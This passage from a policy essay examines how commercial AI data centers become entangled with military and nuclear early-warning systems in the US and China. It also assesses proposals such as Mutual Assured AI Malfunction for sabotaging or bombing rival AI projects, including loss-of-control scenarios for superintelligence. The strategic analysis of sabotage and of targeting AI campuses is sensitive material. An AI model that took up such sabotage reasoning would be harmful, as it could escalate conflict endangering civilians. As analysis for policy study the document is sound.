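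A company may propose a power plant alone or, as the Army prefers, a power plant with a data center. *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the notice: "Proposals for a data center-only will not be considered." *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the developer must also be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails.

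That requirement gives the Army emergency power without having to pay for the whole plant, but it also ties the base to the commercial campus. At Southaven, the government had to argue that a private company's turbines mattered to the armed forces, while on these bases that would be written into the lease. An attacker who bombed the power plant to shut down the AI chips would also destroy the base's backup supply, and if the same attack damaged the public grid, the base might need that supply immediately.

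The Army gave up its own nuclear weapons in the early 1990s, so most of the nine bases have little to do with them. Lewis-McChord, near Seattle, is an exception because the Air Force runs part of it and the airlift wing there is trained to transport nuclear weapons. The base also houses the Western Air Defense Sector, which watches for aircraft and cruise missiles over the western United States for NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command. Other systems detect ballistic missiles. Even so, of the places on these lists, Lewis-McChord would come closest to the opening case of a commercial campus with a warning center nearby. The request for proposals doesn't suggest that the campus and the sector would share computers, and the Army could choose a plot far from the sector's operations room. A foreign government that fired missiles at the base would still have to explain why it hadn't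 struck one of the many data centers elsewhere.

Placing AI data centers on military bases may deter attacks, because an attacker would know that hitting a base could kill soldiers and their families and start a war. For the same reason, an attack that did happen would be more dangerous. A president could more easily treat a strike on a data center in an industrial park as a limited attack on a company. Putting commercial data centers on bases also works against the legal duty to keep civilian property away from military objectives where feasible. It would also make it harder for the United States to show a rival that a campus does only commercial work, even when that is true.

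## 2017 to 2026: Chinese military use of commercial AI

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) also wants AI from commercial companies. It names the models it wants in public tenders, but there is very little public information about where the computers are. A foreign planner can read court filings about Southaven but has no comparable public records for a data center in Inner Mongolia.

### Military-civil fusion

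Military-civil fusion is China's policy of making civilian technology and industry available to its armed forces, and the reverse. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces the idea to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to also produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion itself in 2007, and Xi Jinping has since made it central to defense policy.

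The policy relies partly on financial incentives. Procurement reforms are meant to make it easier for civilian companies to bid for military contracts, and registered suppliers can get subsidies and access to contracts that the PLA never advertises. Laws also support the policy. Remler (2026) points out in *Red Lines* that the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges every organization and citizen to help with intelligence work, and that the Cybersecurity Law requires companies to cooperate with the security services. A 2010 law lets the state requisition civilian property when it mobilizes for war.

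Remler concludes that no Chinese company has the legal grounds or political freedom to refuse the party. That is probably true of a company that receives a direct order, but it doesn't show how often the party gives such orders, and Remler accepts that practical obstacles slow the PLA's adoption of civilian AI. McFaul and colleagues describe the procurement reforms as a mixed success. They found many new suppliers but could not tell whether military-civil fusion had brought them in.

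Chinese officials say that other countries' armed forces also use civilian technology, and the Pentagon does have contracts with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. But American companies, unlike Chinese ones, can refuse and go to court, as Anthropic did with mixed results.

### What the PLA has tried to buy

Much of the public evidence comes from procurement notices collected by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). An early CSET study, *Harnessed Lightning*, analyzed 343 AI-related equipment contracts from a sample of more than 66,000 procurement records published in 2020, when AI was a small part of what the PLA bought.

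McFaul and colleagues looked at 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. Eleven of the fifteen most successful suppliers were state-owned companies or research institutions with defense ties. But of the 338 organizations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership.

The 2,090 notices that listed a price total only $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each, roughly the price of a single server with eight advanced AI chips. The researchers also counted robots, virtual-reality systems and logistics software as AI-related. They had no access to classified contracts, so the PLA must have spent more.

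*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the same two years. The PLA wanted software to help choose targets and to predict unrest from news and social media. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Budgets were mostly small and deadlines were often only three to six months away, which suggests the PLA was mainly experimenting.

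Both studies stop at the end of 2024, just before DeepSeek's R1 model drew wide attention to Chinese AI. Two committees of the US House of Representatives examined newer notices in a joint report, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published in November. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes five of these notices.

| Date | What the PLA wanted | Models named |
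|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI for a military office network | Zhipu's GLM |
| January 2026 | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" | DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen |
| May 2026 | Software and AI agents developed on a network with no internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax |
| July 2, 2026 | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |
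| July 10, 2026 | A training range for cyber operations, including attacks | DeepSeek |

### Prototypes and fielded systems

A procurement notice shows only what an office hoped to buy. The House committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

Research papers provide some evidence of prototypes. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Many of the researchers used distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's outputs. A team at the Academy of Military Sciences used it to run a target-recognition model on tactical hardware. This work was further along than a tender, but the operations, which involved drones, ships and unmanned submarines, were simulated.

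There is less evidence of AI in regular service. The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) describes the AI features that Chinese arms makers advertised in 2024 as modest or aspirational. The unmanned systems on show generally needed people to program fixed targets in advance or steer them remotely. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Admiral Sam Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, had said the PLA was already using AI to increase its combat power. In the Senate testimony it quotes, however, Paparo describes only how Chinese officers think AI could help with targeting and strategic decisions.

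Cyber operations are the main exception. The Pentagon says hackers linked to the Chinese state have used AI to conduct reconnaissance and help deceive their victims. Remler cites an Anthropic report that a group, probably Chinese, carried out an almost fully automated hacking campaign. The group used Anthropic's model, so one of the best-documented Chinese operations with commercial AI presumably ran on an American company's computers.

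### Accusations against companies

American officials have accused several Chinese developers of helping the PLA. In January 2025, the Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. The House committees later found that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence bureau had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

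The Pentagon listed Tencent as a Chinese military company in January 2025. Tencent said the listing was a mistake. That November, the *Financial Times* reported on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba had helped the PLA with operations against American targets. Alibaba called the allegations completely false.

John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote in a letter the committee published that DeepSeek runs on advanced Nvidia chips barred from export to China. Nvidia replied that the PLA had plenty of Chinese chips and no reason to depend on American ones. But Probasco and colleagues found evidence that the PLA was looking for advanced American-designed chips.

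Moonshot has denied a different charge, that it built its Kimi K3 model by distilling American ones. The Chinese government rejects such accusations as AI "hegemonism" and says American companies do similar things.

These denials are hard to test, partly because a company may not know who uses its models. DeepSeek, Alibaba and the others publish the weights of many models for anyone to download. Airbnb runs a customized version of Alibaba's Qwen on computers in the United States, and told the House investigators that it had not paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one. A PLA unit could also run Qwen without a payment or agreement, and Alibaba could then truthfully say that it had supplied nothing.

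### Where the computers are

Most of the notices in the table are for models that run locally or on internal networks, which suggests that the PLA would run them on computers it controls. Researchers in PLA Unit 96941, an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, wrote that outside models were unsuitable for classified information. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarize software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries to get one that could run entirely inside military networks.

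With this arrangement, the PLA and civilian users share only a model. But an isolated network can be in almost any building. Amazon's top-secret cloud is isolated too, and the notices don't rule out a locked military hall on a commercial campus. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (Antonio-Vila, 2025) reports that China had built or announced more than 250 AI data centers by mid-2024. Since 2022 the government has steered new construction toward eight national computing hubs, several of them far inland. Cloud companies, telecom operators and local authorities all run facilities in these hubs, and there seems to be no reliable public list of which facilities do military work.

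A chip shortage could push the PLA to share more computing hardware with companies. Remler cites an estimate that the United States would have more than ten times China's computing capacity if it exported no advanced chips. Zhipu has said it is "pushing every chip to its limit just to serve inference". A military laboratory that needs thousands of chips for a month might sensibly rent them instead of building its own cluster, at least if the data isn't secret. Companies may have few chips to spare in peacetime, but the state could take them in a war.

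### China's warning system

China has been building a system to detect incoming missiles early enough to fire back before they land. According to the Department of Defense, infrared satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command center within three to four minutes. China probably added two of these satellites in 2024 and early 2025. Large ground radars probably confirm the satellites' warnings, and the PLA's Aerospace Force has access to the radars' data.

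The Pentagon calls this plan "early warning counterstrike". It continues the shift that Bahney and Péczeli described in 2021, and parts of it now appear to be in place. China has probably loaded more than 100 of its new silos with missiles. In December 2024 the PLA practiced launching several intercontinental missiles in quick succession. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 600 warheads, and the Pentagon expects more than 1,000 by 2030.

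Under such a plan, Chinese computers have to turn satellite readings into a judgment within minutes. A mistake could lead China to use nuclear weapons first by accident, despite its pledge never to do so, because its leaders would be responding to an attack that did not exist. The location of that processing therefore matters a great deal.

The Pentagon's account of the warning system includes satellites, radars and a command center, but no commercial data center or AI company. There seems to be no other public evidence of such a link, though secrecy could explain that. The army considers outside models unfit for its classified files, so it probably doesn't send missile-warning data through Alibaba's public cloud. A separate military hall on a shared site is more plausible, but that is also a guess.

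Official Chinese statements do not settle whether military command systems share computing infrastructure with commercial AI. China has affirmed that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) discusses the PLA newspaper's long-standing position that AI cannot replace commanders. Both statements are about who makes decisions, so a general could comply with them while relying on a data center that also trains chatbots.

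### What a strike planner could not rule out

Suppose American planners are considering a missile strike on a Chinese AI campus, as some proposals for slowing China's AI would require. Like the attacker in the opening case, they have no evidence that the campus supports missile warning, but they might lack that evidence even if it did. American intelligence agencies surely know more than the public, but they may not know what is in every hall.

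Chinese leaders would know, or could find out, what the building contained. If it had nothing to do with nuclear forces, their warning system would still work and they could see that no ballistic missiles were following. They would be less sure what the Americans thought they were hitting. American officials and researchers have argued for years that Chinese AI companies serve the party and its army, so Chinese leaders could easily conclude that the United States had attacked what it considered a military site and would go on to attack others.

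The situation would be much worse if the campus did process warning data. Washington might truthfully say it hadn't known, but to accept that, Beijing would have to believe the Americans had picked that campus out of more than 250 by chance. PLA doctrine would make this harder to believe, since it calls for paralyzing an enemy by striking its communications, sensors and command systems. Officers who would start a war that way may expect the United States to do the same. Talmadge's warning that Chinese leaders could mistake conventional attacks for an attempt to disarm them would then apply to a strike aimed only at AI.

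Explaining the strike might also be difficult. China suspended its arms control consultations with the United States in April 2024. Probasco and colleagues add that the PLA's interest in using AI to interpret world events could complicate crisis management. Chinese leaders might receive an American assurance alongside an AI model's estimate of whether it was true.

The Chinese experts whom Zhao and Li described trust the no-first-use pledge and would probably find this too pessimistic. China could still retaliate with missiles on mobile launchers and submarines after losing one data center, which is a good reason to think its leaders would not respond to a single strike with nuclear weapons. But they could put their forces on alert. The Pentagon thinks Beijing increasingly wants its nuclear weapons to deter conventional intervention as well, which would make an alert harder for Americans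 to interpret.

China could try to reduce the danger by announcing that its warning system never uses commercial sites. But American planners who believed the announcement might feel freer to bomb those sites, so Chinese leaders have a reason to say nothing.

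## 2018 to 2026: AI in missile warning, missile defense and nuclear command

The United States has published much more about its missile-warning system than China has. The locations of the large American radars are public, but it is much harder to find out which software sorts their readings or whose computers run it. Public information suggests that the US armed forces use AI mainly in intelligence and air defense, which are peripheral to nuclear warning, and that a new missile-defense program called Golden Dome could bring AI closer to the core warning functions.

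### Before a launch

The best-documented uses of AI come before the warning system has detected anything, when analysts look for signs that a country is preparing to fire, such as mobile launchers leaving their garrisons. Analysts have far more satellite images than they can examine. In 2018 Reuters reported on a secret Pentagon research effort to use AI to anticipate launches of nuclear-capable missiles and to track mobile launchers, including in North Korea. The Pentagon had started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, and the project grew into the Maven Smart System.

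These tools can affect how people respond to an alarm, even though they don't raise it. An officer who has read that Russian launchers are dispersing will probably take a flash over Siberia more seriously. Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general who once ran Project Maven, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that leaders may not know that AI has shaped their picture of a crisis. He considers it almost certain that AI will spread through the systems around nuclear command.

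### Detecting and tracking a missile

Computers have helped detect attacks since the 1950s, when the Air Force built a computer network to turn radar readings into aircraft tracks. By the 1970s, Hays writes, the warning satellites relied on automated recognition of a missile's infrared signature. Engineers wrote the rules for those programs, whereas a machine-learning model derives its rules from examples. It may therefore handle messy data better, but its mistakes are harder to predict. No country has launched a large nuclear attack on another, so developers would have to train a warning model on test launches and simulations.

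Today's main warning satellites, the Space-Based Infrared System, process some signals on board and send raw data to the ground, mostly to Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado. The Space Force is modernizing the ground software. Officials are exploring AI that could distinguish a missile from space debris or reflected sunlight, but there is no public evidence that the certified warning system uses machine learning for this.

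The armed forces are adding many smaller satellites in lower orbits. *Space Force orders 36 more Golden Dome missile-tracking satellites, for $1.75 billion* (Dinner, 2026) reported on the latest purchase in July. A low satellite soon passes out of view of a missile, so several must share their observations to track it. Processing the data on board avoids the delay of sending it all to the ground first. *Sensor to shooter* (Airforce Technology, 2026) refers to "orbital data centres" for Golden Dome. A missile strike on a data center in Tennessee could stop software on the ground that combines the satellites' reports, but it would not stop a computer in orbit.

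Hays notes that a reading from the older, certified satellites might be enough on its own to wake the president. Officials have not yet decided how much weight to give lower-quality data from the new satellites. If AI merges all the readings into one track, an officer may find it harder to tell which kind of satellite the alarm came from.

### Assessing an attack

The warning system then combines the satellite and radar data, and officers at NORAD in Colorado judge whether North America is under attack. There is less evidence of AI at this step. The Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in cluttered data, but its job is to shoot missiles down, so its experiments don't show that NORAD uses the same software to warn the president.

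NORAD has gone further with aircraft and cruise missiles. In 2023 its air defense sector in New York State received the first version of Cloud-Based Command and Control, a system that combines hundreds of radar feeds. The Air Force designed it to use machine learning to suggest courses of action. Cruise missiles can carry nuclear warheads, so this may be the closest publicly known link between cloud software and nuclear warning. The cloud is not necessarily commercial, since the armed forces also run clouds on their own premises.

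Experts disagree about how far AI has spread into nuclear command itself. Saltini and colleagues consider it "highly likely" that advanced AI is being integrated. Shanahan, writing two months later, found no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems.

Both claims seem too strong. Saltini and colleagues rely partly on OpenAI's work with the nuclear weapons laboratories and on Anthropic's classified tests of Claude with the National Nuclear Security Administration. But the laboratories play no part in missile warning, and Anthropic was testing its model's capabilities and risks in the nuclear field.

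Shanahan quotes testimony that points the other way. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then the head of US Strategic Command, told senators that the command would use AI to speed up human decisions. In the same statement, which Hays quotes at greater length, Cotton mentioned opportunities to move toward "adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". This is a fairly clear statement of intent, but it doesn't show that anyone has installed AI in those systems.

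### The president's decision

Cotton also promised that a human would stay "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress took a similar position in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025. According to Hays, the United States has made no explicit policy decision to use AI at critical points in nuclear decision-making.

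Uses under discussion include software that simulates how an adversary might react to each of the president's options, and software that finds a new route for a message when an enemy jams the usual one. Hays rates scheduling antenna maintenance as low risk and automatic rerouting as medium risk, because rerouting could accidentally leave an important official out of a conference. The high risks include assessments from opaque models that leave people less time to decide, and advice that leaders treat as authoritative because they are in a hurry.

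Better warning software could also confirm a launch a few minutes sooner, giving the president time to consult more advisers. But the military might use those minutes to prepare a faster response instead, and it is hard to predict which would happen in a crisis.

### Golden Dome

In May 2025, President Trump announced plans for Golden Dome, a system meant to defend the whole United States against missiles with sensors and interceptors on land, at sea and in space. Early plans included a land-based version of the Navy's Aegis system and the Army's THAAD and Patriot interceptors, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome Czar Studying Architecture Options*. Interceptors in orbit would be new. Jamison (2026) reported in *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors* that the Space Force has chosen several companies to build prototypes and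 plans test flights in 2027.

The Pentagon now has what it calls a "defined architecture" for Golden Dome but has not published it. Officials want a first working version by the summer of 2028 and the complete system in 2035, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

The services built their radars and interceptors separately, and many were never meant to work together. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, described the new command software as a "glue layer" that would let officers control all of them, GovCon Wire reported. Nine companies are building it. Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon joined the original six, which reportedly included Palantir and Anduril, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists.

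Officials say the software has worked in tests, but little about the tests is public. In March 2026 Guetlein said a live demonstration had shown it to be "comparable" to existing Army and Missile Defense Agency systems, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Industry Consortium Conducts Live C2 Demonstration for Golden Dome*. The first large-scale tests followed, including one in June at White Sands, New Mexico. They were meant to check the software and new links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). In November the program's deputy director said the software had "passed with flying colors" but gave few details.

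SpaceX has some of the largest known contracts. *SpaceX Gets Nearly $4.2 Billion Nod From Space Force For Initial SB-AMTI* (Wolfe, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the Space Force awarded the company nearly $2.3 billion for a satellite data network and, two days later, nearly $4.2 billion for satellites that track aircraft. *A Closer Look at the USSF’s Space Data Network Backbone* (Host, 2026) explains that the network is meant to carry data for weapon systems such as Golden Dome over fast optical links. SpaceX is also among the companies building the command software.

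SpaceX owns xAI, which trains Grok, so the same company may soon both train Grok and carry missile-defense data. If one of its AI campuses were attacked, American officials would have to check whether anything for Golden Dome had been running there.

It is less clear who will provide the cloud. In October 2026 Bloomberg reported that Google was in early talks to help protect Golden Dome's data. The Pentagon was considering a group of companies that would keep data flowing to the command software even if an enemy cut landlines and other connections. *Google is in talks to protect data for Trump's $185bn Golden Dome* (Stanciuc, 2026), which relays Bloomberg's report, says the talks covered storage, networking and cybersecurity. A Pentagon official said the department had not made a final decision on the group or its members. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against the company's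 work on Project Maven, and Google let that contract lapse.

Google can install its servers inside a military building. If the Pentagon required that in a deal with Google, missile-defense data would not share servers with customers' email. The Pentagon has not announced where the command software will run.

In March 2026, Guetlein raised the official cost estimate for Golden Dome from $175 billion to $185 billion, saying the Pentagon had asked for more space systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Official Leading Golden Dome Raises Price by $10 Billion* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The two figures may not cover the same things, since the Pentagon hasn't published the design. Senators have asked for an independent estimate.

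Congress has provided nearly $25 billion. For 2027 the Pentagon asked for $17.1 billion in a one-time bill and only $398 million in the regular budget. Senate appropriators objected and proposed adding $9.4 billion to the regular amount instead. Guetlein had warned in August that the uncertainty put the program at risk, so the 2028 date may slip.

### How missile defense could bring AI into nuclear warning

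An infrared satellite detects the heat of a missile's rocket engine but not the type of warhead the missile carries. The same reading can go to NORAD, where officers judge whether the president needs to know, and to missile-defense software that calculates where an interceptor could hit the missile.

Missile defense has much less time. The engines of an intercontinental missile burn for about three to five minutes, and an interceptor in orbit would have to reach the missile in that time to stop it before it releases its warheads and decoys. NORAD's officers also have only minutes, but their first duty is to avoid a false alarm, so if they can, they wait for a second kind of sensor to confirm the attack.

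The case for automation is therefore stronger in missile defense. In September 2026 Guetlein said that people could approve everything in peacetime and that the system could move toward "more and more automation" as a threat accelerated. Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support the program, argue in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (2026) that nobody would have time to approve each shot in a large attack, so software would have to match interceptors to missiles and decide which objects were decoys. Peck reported in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) that the Pentagon was also looking that month for AI to sort out confusing missile-defense data.

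AI could reach nuclear warning without a formal decision to put it there. Suppose a commercial cloud runs the software that combines satellite tracks for Golden Dome. NORAD's officers find the software's display clearer than their own and start checking it first. After a few years, the older display still works, but few officers have practice using it. If an attack on the cloud company disabled the newer one during a crisis, officers would still receive the satellites' warnings but might take longer to interpret them.

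The same software might also be used in a regional war. Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control* reported that American forces overseas could adopt it. Chinese commanders might then want to disable it so that their conventional missiles could reach American bases. American leaders could misread an attack on the software as preparation for a nuclear strike, or fear that they were running out of time to limit the damage from one.

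Golden Dome's vice director said in August that the architecture relied on disaggregation, or spreading functions across many separate systems. If the command software runs in several places, losing one data center may barely weaken the defense. But the attacker would still have hit part of the US homeland's missile defense, and American leaders might respond before they knew how well the backups were working.

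### How soon the loss of AI would matter

Four functions that people often group as "nuclear AI" depend on AI to very different degrees. The time estimates in the table are rough judgments based on what each function does.

| Function | AI's role | Fallback if it fails | When people would notice | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch decision | No acknowledged role in the decision, though AI may shape the intelligence behind it | The president, advisers and existing war plans | Probably not at all for the decision itself; within hours for the intelligence | Whether staff use AI to prepare options |
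| Warning assessment | Under exploration, with related experiments in missile defense | Older software, two kinds of sensor, trained officers and alternate command centers | Within minutes, if officers had come to rely on it | Which software NORAD uses and where it runs |
| Missile defense control | Planned for Golden Dome | Existing control systems for each type of interceptor | Within seconds during an attack | The architecture, the cloud provider and the limits on automation |
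| Planning and logistics | In general military use | Staff doing the work by hand | After days or weeks | How much nuclear planners use it |

The bottom row has the most AI today and the least need for it in an emergency. Missile defense is the opposite, because Golden Dome's software isn't yet in service but could become essential within seconds of an attack starting.

Most of these fallbacks exist because the AI is new and the older equipment is still in place. Commanders will be tempted to retire that equipment to save money. Each removal would make the AI harder to do without, and a foreign government probably wouldn't hear about it.

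### What the United States and China have said about human control

The American and Chinese governments have made promises about only the first of these functions. On November 16, 2024, President Biden and President Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan calls this encouraging but points out that it isn't binding. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in a UN working paper in 2022. The State Department included one in the draft of an international declaration on military AI, but the final version didn't mention nuclear weapons.

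Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Thorbecke (2026) reported that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

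Bessent's version would cover far more than the 2024 statement, because most military decisions have nothing to do with nuclear weapons. It is also much vaguer. A person who approves a target list drawn up by software is "involved", and so is one who switches on an automated missile defense and watches it work.

None of these statements prevents a warning system from depending on AI. The president alone can order an American launch, but cannot examine the infrared data and count the missiles. With as little as 15 minutes before impact, the president has to trust officers, who have to trust their computers. If those computers used AI, a false alarm or a sudden loss of service could change what the president believed without reducing the president's authority.

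Human judgment can fail too, as it did in 1988 when the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Hays uses the case as a warning about automated speed, but the ship's computer had correctly recorded that the plane was climbing. Some of the crew reported that it was descending toward them, and the captain gave the order to fire. Better software might help in such a situation, but only if people can read it correctly when they are frightened.

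Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. A president who knew AI had been used could at least ask what the conclusion would be without it. The rule would be hard to follow. An analyst might use a chatbot to summarize intercepted messages, and days later the summary could be one line in a briefing by someone who doesn't know a chatbot wrote it.

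## 2025 to 2026: proposals to stop rival AI projects by force

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, wrote that governments should be willing to bomb a data center that defied an international ban on large training runs. American strategists have since begun to discuss attacking AI projects as part of great-power rivalry, even without such a ban. In August 2026 a Washington think tank listed bombing Chinese data centers as an option for the United States to consider. By then Iran had struck several data centers in the Gulf, according to Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026).

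### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out the best-known of these proposals in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They called the proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

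Hendrycks and colleagues give two reasons why a state might attack a rival's AI project before it is finished. If the rival built a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far surpasses people in nearly every field, and kept control of it, the rival might gain enough power to threaten every other state's survival. If the rival lost control of it, everyone would be in danger. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI powers already face this threat of attack, because large AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. They expect a government that knows this to hesitate before making a bid for dominance.

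| Step | What the attacker does | How it could look at a site with military work (not part of the MAIM proposal) |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Gathers information about the project | Preparation to disable military computers, since spying and sabotage can begin with the same intrusion |
| Covert sabotage | Secretly spoils the training run | An unexplained fault, and then a hostile act once investigators find the cause |
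| Open cyberattack | Visibly shuts down the data center or its power | An attempt to cut off a military service |
| Physical attack | Destroys chips and buildings | An attack on the homeland and on the armed forces |
| Broader hostilities | Threatens or attacks targets unrelated to AI | War |

Hendrycks and colleagues thought physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, and wanted states to improve their cyber capabilities to avoid resorting to them. They also proposed ways to keep an attack limited. States would explain to one another in advance the steps they might take, so that a government whose data center had just failed would understand what had happened and what might come next. Companies would build large data centers far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos. States would press their rivals to accept inspections, which would help them tell a dangerous project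 from a data center that only runs consumer services.

### What MAIM assumes about the target

These measures suit a campus that only trains a company's model. The campus in the opening case trains a frontier model and also helps to detect missiles. Even if an attacker were right that the model was dangerous, an attack could unintentionally destroy equipment used for missile detection.

Building in remote places may even make this more likely. Much of the empty land that American AI companies can lease belongs to the government, and some of it is at nuclear sites such as Savannah River. Fermi America is building its campus beside Pantex. An attack on these places would endanger fewer civilians than one near a large city, but it would be much closer to nuclear weapons work.

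Inspections would also miss part of the problem. A company might let foreign inspectors into a training hall, but the armed forces would be very unlikely to admit them to a classified hall next door, so the inspectors could be satisfied about the model without learning anything about the missile-warning computers.

The agreed steps are ordered by method of attack, but the country attacked will also care about what it has lost. A cyberattack that stopped an early-warning computer could alarm a president more than a bomb that wrecked a half-built data center for training AI.

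MAIM might also give governments a reason to mix military and commercial work on purpose. If rivals are likely to sabotage an AI project, its owner could put military computers beside it in the hope of deterring them. Kroenig and Massa's argument that entanglement can deter attacks would then apply to AI, but any attack would be more dangerous. There seems to be no public evidence that a government has done this deliberately.

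### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue that MAIM lacks the clear trigger that made nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so a government that tolerated last month's model has no obvious reason to risk war over a slightly better one.

Rivals may also lack the information they need to stop a project. Today's training campuses are easy to find, but developers could spread a training run over several sites or build underground. Even if a campus is visible, its size doesn't show how dangerous its model is.

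Wildeford and Delaney add that victims may not know whom to blame, because an advanced AI could carry out a cyberattack in another country's style. This could be very dangerous at a site with warning computers, since the victim might suspect whichever nuclear power it was already confronting. The objection applies much less to a missile attack, because the victim's satellites and radars would usually show where the missiles came from.

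Nuclear deterrence also depends on forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a state could count on such forces against a rival with far more advanced AI. But sabotage under MAIM is supposed to happen before the rival has a superintelligence, so this objection seems less important than their doubt that sabotage would work at all. The victim could rebuild the data center or move the training run elsewhere, in which case the attacker would have risked a war to gain a few months.

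They also think the victim could deter the sabotage, and they cite the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review as a warning that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Faced with that threat, Chinese leaders might prefer to accept the risks of American AI. The 2018 policy is out of date, but it covered significant attacks on civilian infrastructure as well as on nuclear command and warning systems. It might therefore have applied to an attack on an ordinary training campus, and it would have applied more clearly to an attack on a campus that processed missile warnings.

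### Replies and an alternative

In a reply below the article, someone who evidently helped write *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a red line. A state would cross it by setting thousands of AIs to do AI research without human researchers, so that each generation of AI helps build the next. The writer expects this to take months, long enough for rivals to notice and disrupt it, and thinks governments could adjust the line through official and unofficial talks. But a data center needs power and cooling whether its chips do research or answer customers' questions, so rivals would probably need spies or inspectors to know that a state had crossed the line.

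Another defender of the paper conceded that it should have been clearer about whether MAIM describes the world or recommends a policy. The defender thinks it does both, because AI projects are vulnerable today and states should keep them that way, for example by concentrating their chips in a few places and disclosing what the chips are used for.

The same defender counted stealing a model's weights as sabotage, because it narrows the gap between rivals. Theft is much less likely than an explosion to look like the start of a nuclear war, and it could satisfy a state afraid of falling behind. But it would not reassure a state that feared loss of control, because two countries would then have the dangerous model.

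Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* later restated the MAIM argument as three claims and two conclusions. Its physical targets include energy infrastructure as well as chips. An attack on energy infrastructure could also cut off emergency power at bases where the Army wants a commercial power plant to supply both a data center and the base.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), RAND researchers David Frelinger and Karl Mueller recommend making the AI industry more resilient, which is nearly the opposite of keeping AI projects vulnerable. They draw on the Cold War, when the nuclear rivalry stabilized as each side learned to protect enough of its forces to survive an attack.

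A rival has less reason to bomb a campus if the developer can soon resume work somewhere else, and building spare capacity doesn't require the two governments to agree. But if companies put that capacity on military bases for protection, they would create more of the shared sites that make an attack dangerous.

### *Superpowers and AGI*

Wildeford and Delaney assumed that the United States would lead in AI and that China would do the sabotage. Jacob Stokes, a national security official in the Obama administration, considered the reverse in *Superpowers and AGI*, which the Center for a New American Security published on August 27, 2026. Stokes examines how the United States and China would compete if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at a human level on a wide variety of tasks, were imminent or already existed. He does not predict when AGI will arrive.

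News accounts differ on whether Stokes proposed military strikes in the report or only in later remarks. The Taiwanese outlet i-Media's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026) describes the report's recommendation as a scenario exercise and discusses the strikes mainly in connection with an online event. WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026) says the report names conventional weapons.

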